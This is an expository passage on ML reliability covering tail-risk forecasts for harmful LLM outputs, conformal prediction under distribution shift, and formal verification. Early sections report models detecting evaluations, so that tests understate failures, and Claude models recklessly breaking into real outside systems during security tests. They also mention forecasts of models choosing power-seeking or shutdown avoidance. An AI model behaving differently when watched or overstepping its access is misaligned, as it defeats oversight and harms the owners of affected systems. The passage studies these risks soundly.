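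To check their forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From as few as 100 of these queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 later ones, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful answer. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value, compared with 72% over all the combinations of test and later queries they tried. The average error over all combinations was 1.7 powers of ten, so the forecasts outside that factor of 10 must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that even these errors were small in absolute terms.

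Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The method's estimates were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of concentrating on the highest.

In a smaller experiment that counted any answer with useful harmful content as a success, Jones and colleagues correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one query would succeed in more than half of attempts. They also forecast how often models given different instructions would choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the worst-case probability were off by only 0.05 on average, but the questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not reflect what models do in open-ended work.

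A model can be risky in use even if each query carries little risk. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate each query's risk and uses extreme value theory to predict how risky the worst query in a larger set will be. Its formula multiplies the probabilities for separate queries, which requires the queries to be independent draws from one distribution.

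Jones and colleagues made the same assumption and tested their forecasts over at most three powers of ten. Extending the forecasts from thousands of queries to billions requires the curve to keep its shape over at least three more powers of ten. Their simulated attackers also did not learn from the model's answers, but real attackers do. Developers can reduce this problem by testing with queries from past users or a trial release, and by updating the forecast as they monitor the model in use.

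### When a test does not resemble use

Using queries from real users would make a test more representative, but a language model may still behave differently if something reveals that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a November 2026 report on the model's safety tests, described increased signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated.

If a model can identify tests, its results can greatly understate its failure rate. Suppose a model fails on one realistic task in 1,000 but never on a task that it identifies as a test. If it identifies 90% of tests, engineers who run 10,000 tests should expect one failure instead of ten. With one failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.05%, half the true rate of 0.1%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the limit even more misleading, because the limit would approach 0.01%, the failure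 rate on tests.

A model may behave differently when its input contains signs of a test. This is a form of distribution shift, and it is harder to correct than a difference in the share of night images because engineers may not know which details gave the test away. More realistic tests can help, but a model may recognise a test without any outward sign. A low failure rate in such a test therefore supports a claim about use only if engineers have some reason to think the model would have behaved the same way without the signs of a test.

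A test environment can also differ from what its designers believe it to be. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

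In these incidents, the models did real harm while treating their surroundings as a test. The usual worry about evaluations is the reverse, that models behave well because they are being tested. No number of trials in a properly isolated simulation would have measured this risk, because breaking into a simulated system is the assigned task there and counts as a success.

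## Can prediction sets stay reliable as conditions change?

A test result describes a network's answers as a group, but people who rely on a single answer want to know how far off it might be. Linear regression gives them a prediction interval. Neural networks normally don't, but engineers can add one using conformal prediction. This method replaces each answer with a prediction set, which is a range of numbers or a list of labels, and guarantees how often such sets contain the true answer, a frequency called coverage. The guarantee requires exchangeable data, but not the linear relationship or normal errors that linear regression assumes.

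### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a bus company has a network that predicts journey times, and wants intervals that contain the true time for at least 90% of journeys. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. The company sets aside some journeys that it did not use for training. These are the calibration data. In this example there are nine.
2. It runs the network on each of them and records the size of the error. In order, the errors are 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8, 3.6 and 4.7 minutes.
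3. With n calibration errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, it takes the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number. Here k = 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the threshold is the largest error, 4.7 minutes.
4. It adds and subtracts the threshold from each new prediction. If the network predicts a journey of 32 minutes, the interval runs from 27.3 to 36.7 minutes.

The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new journey too. With ten calibration errors and a 90% target, it gives the tenth smallest error, which guarantees coverage of 10/11, or about 91%. The ninth smallest would guarantee only 9/11, or about 82%. With eight errors, k would be 9, but there is no ninth error, so the company could guarantee 90% coverage only with an interval that contains every number.

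For a network that chooses among labels, the error score can be 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The prediction set then contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every type of road sign to which the network assigns at least a 15% probability.

### Why the guarantee holds for any network

The proof uses the same counting argument as the earlier example of 19 test errors and a twentieth. The nine calibration errors and the error on the new journey make ten in all. Because the company fixed the network before it looked at the calibration data and applies the same calculation to every journey, the ten errors are exchangeable if the journeys are. Each error is then equally likely to be the largest. The true time falls outside the interval only if the new error exceeds all nine calibration errors,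 which has a chance of at most 1 in 10.

Only the network's errors matter here, so the network can be as large and nonlinear as the company likes. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data extremely poorly. A poor model gets wide intervals. For example, a network that predicted 30 minutes for every journey could still have 90% coverage, perhaps with intervals of plus or minus 20 minutes.

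The 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as over new journeys, so coverage can be lower with a particular set. If all nine calibration errors are among the smallest 80% of the errors the network makes, the company's intervals will cover at most 80% of future journeys. The chance of this is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. With 1,000 calibration journeys, coverage would usually be between 88% and 92%.

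### Coverage for a particular input

Average coverage can hide failures on particular kinds of input, just as an average error rate can. If 2% of road-sign images come from night driving, prediction sets that contain the right answer for 92% of daytime images and no night images still have 90% coverage overall. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case, in which a model has memorised 90% of a population and learned nothing about the rest. Its sets can reach 90% coverage by containing the right answer for every memorised case and no others.

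What many users would prefer is coverage at each input x:

P(Y is in the set | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Zhou and colleagues note that no method can generally achieve this exactly from a finite sample unless it makes strong assumptions about the distribution or issues trivially large sets. To see why, suppose the inputs are continuous, so that a given input x almost certainly does not occur in the calibration data. Another distribution could be identical except in a tiny region around x, where the answers are completely different. The calibration data would almost certainly look the same under both distributions, so the method would issue the same set at x. To be reliable under every such distribution, that set would have to contain almost every possible answer.

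Engineers can guarantee 90% coverage for both night and daytime images by calibrating on each group separately. About 20 of 1,000 calibration images would come from night driving, which is enough because a 90% target needs at least nine. But this method only works for groups that someone has thought of beforehand.

Zhou and colleagues propose a way to find useful groups. They collect a small labelled data set from the population where people will use the model, and train a second model on part of it to predict where the first is likely to be wrong. They then calibrate on the rest. One version controls coverage separately for inputs on which the first model seems reliable and those on which it does not. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the new population differs from the one used to train the first model, because the calibration data come from the new population. Without such labels, the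 guarantee depends on the assumption that the calibration data resemble the new cases.

### How far coverage can fall

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured how prediction sets performed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The study used a company's supply-chain records for eight tasks, such as predicting the payment terms or the sales office for an order. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from February to July 2020, aiming for 90% coverage, and tested them on later records. The main models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Lee also tried a small neural network.

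| Task | Possible answers | Coverage, February–July 2020 (%) | Coverage afterwards (%) | Drop for trees (points) | Drop for neural network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8 | 13.7 | 77.1 | 60.6 |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5 | 21.8 | 71.6 | 67.1 |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6 | 12.4 | 71.2 | 78.4 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2 | 72.7 | 18.5 | 82.3 |
| Delivery terms (item) | 13 | 95.0 | 83.7 | 11.3 | 24.1 |
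| Plant | 35 | 92.0 | 81.4 | 10.6 | 26.7 |
| Delivery terms (order) | 13 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 8.5 | 42.3 |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The pandemic affected all eight tasks over the same period, yet the trees' coverage fell by 0.1 to 77.1 points, depending on the task. Each calibration set contained more than 35,000 records, so small samples did not cause these drops. When Lee repeated the experiment with periods before the pandemic, coverage fell by no more than 2 points on any task.

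The inputs the models relied on are part of the explanation. For shipping condition and sales group, the most important input was a document identifier whose values hardly overlapped between the training and test periods. For sales office, it was the sales organisation, which changed much less. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight tasks, so they did not reveal which would fail. Accuracy did not reveal this either. On the three tasks with the largest losses for the trees, the model's single best guess was right more often in the test period than before, but its probabilities had changed and the old threshold no longer suited them.

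Lee found that the trees tended to lose more coverage on tasks where one input dominated their predictions. Engineers can check for a dominant input before deployment, but the pattern was weak in the neural network, whose coverage collapsed on two tasks even though no single input dominated.

Coverage can also fall when neither the data nor the model's training has changed. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, published in October, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated prediction sets for eight small language models and then changed two settings used to run them, quantization and temperature. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities.

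Suppose a model has two possible answers and gives A a raw score one unit higher than B. At a temperature of 1, B has a probability of 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. At a temperature of 0.5, the gap between the scaled scores doubles and B's probability falls to about 12%. If engineers calibrated at a temperature of 1 and found that the prediction set should include every answer with a probability of at least 20%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would remove B from the set. The model would still rank A above B, but the set would omit the correct answer whenever that answer was B.

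Doula and Mühlhäuser tested 12 combinations of settings on four benchmarks. Coverage fell most on MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions. When the models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, coverage averaged 90.2% if the calibration had used the same settings, 63.9% if it had used one of the other 11 combinations, and 50.8% if it had used the worst combination for each model. Coverage fell less on CommonsenseQA, an easier benchmark, where the corresponding averages were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%. The effect varied so much between models and data sets that Doula and Mühlhäuser could not rank the settings from safest to riskiest.

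Unlike a pandemic, engineers control this kind of change, so they can recalibrate whenever they change a setting. If they don't know which setting will apply, they can calibrate under each one and use the largest threshold. In the study, this restored the target coverage in nearly all cases but made the prediction sets larger.

### A limit on the loss

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on how much coverage can fall when data are not exchangeable. Their method gives each calibration example i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance. Engineers normally give more weight to examples they expect to resemble the new one, such as recent ones. The new example has a weight of 1, and the method treats its error as infinite because the error is unknown. The threshold is the smallest value for which examples with errors at or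 below it carry at least 90% of the total weight. If every weight is 1, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

The guarantee becomes

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

R is the list of all n + 1 errors, including the new one, and Rⁱ is the same list after calibration example i and the new example swap places. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcomes. If the data are exchangeable, a swap does not change the distribution of the list, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds for any weights. If the examples are independent, each d(R, Rⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of example i and the new example.

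Suppose the bus company records one journey a day and multiplies each journey's weight by 0.99 for every day that passes. If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 a day in total variation distance, coverage falls by at most 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or 2 percentage points. If it drifts by up to 0.001 a day, coverage falls by at most 20 points. After a sudden change, such as the start of roadworks, coverage falls by at most 0.99ᵏ once the company has k days of new data, which is 99 points after one day, 37 after 100 days and 5 after 300.

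Reducing the weight of old data faster would lower these limits, but it could make the intervals too wide to be useful. If each journey's weight were multiplied by 0.9 each day, the total weight of the calibration journeys would never exceed 9, compared with 1 for the new journey. They would always have slightly less than 90% of the total weight, so every 90% interval would have to contain every number.

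The company cannot calculate its loss from the formula, because the distances depend on the distribution of a journey that has not happened yet. Even afterwards, it has only one journey from that day, and little can be learned about a distribution from a single observation. Barber and colleagues say engineers may need only qualitative knowledge, such as that conditions change gradually, to choose good weights. They also acknowledge that if the new case is nothing like the old ones, neither their bound nor any other method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

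When conditions changed gradually, the weights helped. Barber and colleagues used linear regression on about two and a half years of records to predict the amount of electricity transferred between two Australian states. Ordinary conformal prediction had 85.2% coverage instead of the intended 90%, while the weighted version had 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the records, ordinary conformal prediction had 89.9% coverage, so changes over time explain the original shortfall.

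### Weighting under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, only the mixture of inputs changes. If engineers know how it has changed, they can restore the coverage guarantee by giving each example the importance weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), as Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019. The new example also gets the weight of its own input, instead of always 1.

Suppose a calibration set has 95 daytime images and 5 night images, but half of all future images will come from night driving. These are the pedestrian detector's proportions, so the weights are again about 0.53 for a daytime image and 10 for a night image. The calibration images have a total weight of 100 and a new night image adds 10, so the threshold must cover a weight of at least 0.9 × 110 = 99. If the largest calibration error was on a night image, leaving that image out would reduce the covered weight to 90. The threshold then has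 to be set cautiously, at the largest error, because there are so few night images and each has a large weight.

The guarantee requires the exact ratio Q(x)/P(x). This ratio is easy to calculate for two groups in known proportions, but engineers have to estimate it for whole images. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (Fang, 2026) points out that errors in the estimate invalidate the guarantee.

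### Adjusting after each miss

When true answers arrive soon after each prediction, engineers can correct the sets as they go. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a simple way to do this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. It starts with α₁ = α and updates the level after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − Zₜ).

At each step t, the method builds the set as if the target miss rate were αₜ. Zₜ is 1 if that set missed the true answer and 0 if it did not, and γ controls how quickly αₜ adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, every miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which tends to widen the next set, and every success raises it by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss.

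The method limits the number of misses without any assumption about the data. Let S be the number of misses in the first T steps. Adding up the updates gives

αₜ₊₁ = α + γ(αT − S) at t = T.

When αₜ is zero or less, the method's prediction set contains every possible answer, so it cannot miss. A miss can occur only when αₜ is above zero, and it lowers αₜ by less than γ, so αₜ stays above −γ. Rearranging the equation shows that the number of misses, S, exceeds αT by less than (α + γ)/γ, which is 11 in this example. Over 1,000 steps, the method can miss at most 111 times, so the realised miss rate exceeds the 10% target by at most 1.1 percentage points. Over 100 steps, the limit is 11 points above the target. These limits hold even if an adversary chooses the data.

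The bus company can use this method because it learns the true journey time within the hour. A hospital that finds out a year later whether a diagnosis was right would keep using outdated prediction sets until then.

The method can also restore coverage by making the sets too large to be useful. When Lee applied it to the supply-chain tasks, coverage for sales groups rose by 71.8 percentage points, but a typical set then contained 74–89% of the 459 possible groups.

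Long-run average coverage is a weak target. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that a method can meet it exactly with sets that are always either empty or contain every possible answer. A company predicting journey times could achieve 90% coverage by answering "any length of time" for nine journeys out of ten and giving an empty set for the other. More realistically, coverage of 80% in winter and 100% in summer also averages 90%.

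Liang and colleagues instead measure how far coverage is from the target at each step and average those gaps, so that opposite gaps in winter and summer cannot cancel out. By this measure, the example above has an average gap of 10 points. To keep the gap small, their method discards old calibration data when the miss rate strays too far from the target. They assume that the data are independent and, in one setting, that the distribution changes abruptly only a limited number of times. If the error scores come from a model trained on separate data, the average gap in that setting shrinks roughly in proportion to √((N + 1)/T), where N is the number of changes and T the number of steps. They also prove that no method of this type can do much better in the worst case.

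### Why no method can protect every prediction

In November 2026, Fang proved that without assumptions about the shift, a method can control the true miss rate νₜ of every single set only by issuing unbounded sets. This rate is the probability that the set will miss, given everything known when the method issues it. Unlike Zₜ, νₜ is not observed directly.

Take any process that generates data and any time t*, and suppose that a method always issues a bounded set at that time. Fang's Proposition 3.1 states that for any ε between 0 and 1 there is a shifted process, with the same distribution for everything up to and including the input at t*, under which

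P(νₜ* ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.01, for example, there is at least a 99% chance that the set has a true miss rate of at least 99%.

The reason is that the method must produce a set before the answer is known. Since the set is bounded, there is some number M such that the set lies between −M and M with probability at least 99%. Suppose conditions change at t* so that the answer is always M + 1. The set then misses the answer with probability at least 99%. The method can't detect the change in advance from earlier data, because those data have the same distribution whether or not the change is about to happen. For the bus company, M + 1 might be the journey time on a day when a bridge closes without notice.

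The same reasoning applies to lists of labels, because any list that leaves out a possible label will miss whenever that label is correct. The proposition does not imply that such a shift is likely. A company that can justify a limit on how quickly journey times change can still get a useful guarantee from Barber and colleagues' bound. But the limit has to come from knowledge of buses and roads, because no amount of calibration data can establish it.

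### What can still be controlled on average

A method can control the average miss rate over many predictions without controlling the rate for each one, because a single failure has little effect on a long average. Fang modified adaptive conformal inference so that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the running average of the true miss rates stays below α at every step under any shift. The method counts the observed misses and adds a margin in case there were fewer than the true miss rates implied. It also leaves enough room for the average to stay below α even if the next prediction is certain to miss. When there isn't enough room, it abstains by issuing an interval that contains every number.

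Some abstention is unavoidable. With a target of 5%, a miss that was certain to happen at step 10 would by itself bring the running average to 10%. Any method with this guarantee must therefore almost always abstain for the first 19 steps. With the settings Fang used in simulations, one version of the method abstains for the first 309 steps.

Those simulations ran for 10,000 steps, with abrupt changes after steps 4,000 and 7,000. Under ordinary split conformal prediction, the running average of the true miss rates rose to about 8%, above the 5% target. Under ordinary adaptive conformal inference, the average also exceeded 5% at some point in almost every run. Fang's method kept it below 5% in all 500 runs. In the version that abstains for 309 steps, it peaked at 3.9% in a typical run.

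An error rate averaged over several years can stay below the target even if every prediction in the past week was wrong. Fang therefore also considered averages over only recent predictions, which the method can keep below the target too. But if the window has a fixed length, such as the last 500 predictions, the margin for chance keeps growing while the number of misses allowed in the window stays the same. With a 5% target, the method therefore eventually has to abstain at least 95% of the time. For the method to remain useful indefinitely, the window must grow as monitoring continues, so the guarantee covers an ever longer stretch of the past.

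## What does a mathematical proof about a network guarantee?

Prediction sets control how often a network's answers miss, averaged over many cases. For some purposes an average is not enough. An aircraft designer may want to know that a network will never report a clear path when another aircraft is straight ahead, not just that it will rarely do so. Formal verification tries to prove such statements, which all have the same form:

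for every input x in the region R, the output f(x) has the property P.

For example, R might contain every image that differs from a certain photograph of a stop sign by at most 0.01 in each pixel value, and P might be that the network answers "stop sign". The proof uses only the network's weights, which engineers know exactly, so it needs no assumption about the distribution. It covers every input in R, including any narrow spike that tests would miss. Such a proof is called a robustness certificate. However, engineers must define R and P mathematically, and they learn nothing about inputs outside R.

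### Bounding a small network by hand

Take the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

where x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.3.

The simplest method, interval propagation, works out the range of each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. The smallest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the largest is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. x₁ + x₂ has the same range, and both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The difference between two numbers in [0.8, 1.2] lies in [−0.4, 0.4].

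This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. Since both ReLUs are always active here, the output is (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂, which lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. Interval propagation gives a wider range because it treats the two terms as unrelated. An output of 0.4 would require x₁ to be 1.1 in the first term and 0.9 in the second.

A verifier (a program that searches for such proofs) can avoid this error by keeping the formula −2x₂ instead of a range. It can also divide the region in half. If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.0, both sums lie in [0.8, 1.1], so the output is at most 0.3. If x₁ lies between 1.0 and 1.1, both sums lie in [0.9, 1.2], so the output is again at most 0.3. Every input is in one of these halves, so the property holds throughout the region.

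### Relaxation, then branch and bound

The calculation is harder when a ReLU can be active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. Suppose its input z lies between −1 and 1. Many verifiers then replace the bent graph of ReLU(z) with the triangle described by

ReLU(z) ≥ 0, ReLU(z) ≥ z, and ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2.

This replacement is a relaxation, because the triangle contains every value the ReLU can take and also some that it cannot. At z = 0, it allows any value from 0 to 0.5, although ReLU(0) is 0. All the conditions are now linear, so a computer can quickly calculate bounds on the outputs they allow. If all of those outputs satisfy P, the proof is complete. If some do not, the network may violate P, or the violation may come only from the extra values in the triangle.

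The verifier then handles z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 as separate cases. The ReLU is exactly 0 in the first and exactly z in the second, so neither needs a triangle. The verifier sets aside any case in which it can now prove P and splits the rest at another neuron. This procedure is called branch and bound. With k undecided neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for k = 300. Most searches finish long before reaching that many, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

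A verifier is unlikely to be fast on every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that shows why. Its designer took logical formulas made of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and turned each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Some permitted input produces a certain output exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

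### From 300 neurons to 138 million weights

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, and tried it on a 45-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons. It takes five inputs describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and recommends whichever of five advisories has the lowest score. One property they checked was that the network must not recommend "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

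At the 2026 competition, three verifiers each resolved all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 combinations and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The competition's main track had 3,373 such problems, covering 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, runs relaxation and branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It decided 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on six of the 24 test sets.

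| Task | Weights per network | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
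| Road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min (average) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These shares do not measure how often verification succeeds in general, because people chose the problems to be informative. For both the 100-class photographs and the transformers, the designers left out problems that a simple method could already solve, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The road-sign networks are also unusual, since most of their weights can only be 1 or −1. No verifier proved any property of them, usually because the property was false.

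In 2025 the National Academies judged verification to be orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, and this still holds for modern designs. The results for VGG16 do not contradict it, because VGG16 dates from 2014 and some of the 18 problems change only one pixel. The transformers are closer to current designs, but they have two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The language model Qwen3.5-4B has more than 50,000 times as many weights as these transformers.

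Having many inputs, as well as many weights, can make a network hard to verify. Verifiers handled networks with up to 67 million weights but just two inputs, because they could divide such a small input space into pieces. Dividing the input space is no longer practical with thousands of inputs.

### Mistakes in proofs

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain errors. In the 2025 competition, every property in one set of 50 problems was false by design, with counterexamples that were hard to find. Two verifiers still reported proofs, one for 12 of the properties and the other for 18. Kaulen and colleagues consider such reports a likely sign of a bug.

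False proofs are harder to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In a 2026 competition, a verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the overall winner proved only 123 of them. Nobody has found a counterexample to ACT's proofs, but the designers of the test set had already removed most of the problems for which an attack could find one. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other test sets. Its 200 proofs may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence either way.

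One remedy is for a verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check every step. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal, and the competition does not yet require it.

Rounding is another difficulty, because most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers, whereas computers round the result of every calculation. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another. A proof therefore has to allow for rounding on the hardware that will run the network, as some verifiers do.

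### Certified accuracy

Researchers often summarise a classifier's provable robustness by its certified accuracy. This is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that changing the pixel values by up to ε each cannot alter the label.

Training methods that keep a network's bounds narrow make such proofs easier to find. The 2026 competition included networks trained in this way on the CIFAR-10 photographs. With ε = 2/255, one network had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. With ε = 8/255, a similar network had 57.19% and 35.49%. The training therefore lowers ordinary accuracy considerably, since the ResNet18 discussed earlier, which had no such training, labels about 94% of the same test images correctly.

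Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. A wider network for ε = 2/255 had higher ordinary accuracy (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%). For 14.33% of the images, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit without an answer. This network could therefore be robust on 60.28% to 74.61% of the images. The range for the narrower network is 66.04% to 72.62%, so we can't tell which network is more robust.

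RobustBench, on which accuracy under attack had reached little more than 70%, also uses CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255 for its main ranking, but it counts an image as a success if a fixed collection of strong attacks fails to change the label. A better attack could lower that figure, but it could not lower certified accuracy if the proofs are correct, because they also cover attacks that nobody has invented. The difference between 70% and 35% is due partly to real vulnerability that current attacks miss, partly to the limits of verifiers, and partly to differences between the networks, though nobody knows how much each contributes.

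### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers, so it works for much larger networks. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs the network on each copy. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard guarantee for this classifier in 2019.

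Suppose the network gives the noisy copies label A with probability at least p_A, and gives any other label with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then answers A for every image within a distance of

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences.

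The formula holds because moving the image only shifts the distribution of its noisy copies. If the image moves by a distance r, the probability of A cannot fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the probability of any other label cannot rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ), no matter what the network computes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, these limits are 91% and 9% at a distance of 0.5. The limits meet at 50% when r = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 1.16, which is the certified radius.

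For a colour image with 150,528 pixel values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1.16 allows one value to change from 0 to 1, or all of them to change by about 0.003. A guarantee within this distance does not cover stickers, and neither does one that limits the change to each pixel.

This certificate is weaker than an exact proof because engineers can't calculate p_A for a large network and have to estimate it from a sample of noisy copies. If the network labels all 100,000 copies in a sample A, they can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9 when σ = 0.5. An unlucky sample can still produce a wrong certificate, with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. But the engineers draw the noise themselves, so they know its distribution exactly and don't have to assume anything about how future images arise.

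The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each answer. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for a distance of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a second network to remove the noise before classification.

### Writing down the region and the property

Engineers could express "directly ahead and approaching" for ACAS Xu as ranges of distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can write a comparable formula for all images of a stop sign in fog. According to the National Academies, simple changes to pixels often cannot describe realistic shifts such as a change in the weather.

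Most proofs about images therefore cover only small changes to a particular picture, and they show that the network's answer is stable rather than correct. A network that labels every image "stop sign" is perfectly stable, even when the label is wrong. Engineers can check whether the answer is correct if the test image is labelled, but for a new image without a label, a verifier can prove only that similar images would get the same answer.

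Like the error rate, certified accuracy is an average over test images, so it can change with the share of night images. Each proof remains true, but it covers only images close to an old test image.

Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic regions. In one test set from the competition, R contains the pictures an indoor camera could take after a small movement, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. The best verifiers proved 93 of its 100 properties, but these movements are much smaller than those a robot's camera makes between pictures.

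A more flexible approach, which the National Academies consider promising, trains a second network to produce the changes. In one test set, a network that slants handwritten digits passes them to another that reads them. R is then a range of settings for the slanting network, and six verifiers decided all 72 problems, proving 64. Engineers could in principle do the same for fog, but the proof would cover only the fog that the second network can produce. Whether real fog looks like that has to be checked with data, so distribution shift is still a problem.

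The same difficulty arises with text. The sentence classifiers in the table are meant to recognise, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. The designers collected several rewordings of each sentence, used a language model to turn each one into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing the results as R. A proof covers every point in the box, but some points may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may not be something anyone could write. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, so a proof does not cover everything a user might ask.

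Results for whole language models are very limited. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, would still predict the same next piece of text after tiny changes to the numbers that represent its input. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. However, the result is closer to a well-tested estimate than to a proof, because the method relies on a safety factor of 2, which the researchers adopted after a factor of 1.5 had produced some false certificates.

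The National Academies consider it infeasible to scale existing methods far enough to give meaningful safety guarantees for such models. Even with a faster verifier, proving that a model never gives a harmful answer would require a definition of "harmful" that covers every possible text, including texts whose effects depend on who reads them.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about what happens in the world also needs a description of the world. One competition task is to prove that, under a small drone's controller, a quantity resembling energy keeps falling, so that the drone settles into a stable position. The verifier needs a model of how the drone responds to each command, so the designers supplied a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN decided all 80 problems, but its proofs are about the imitation and apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation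 is accurate.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this approach to AI systems in general. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

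The world model must include every possible effect that matters to the specification and be conservative where feasible. It should also allow for Knightian uncertainty, which can't be expressed as a probability.

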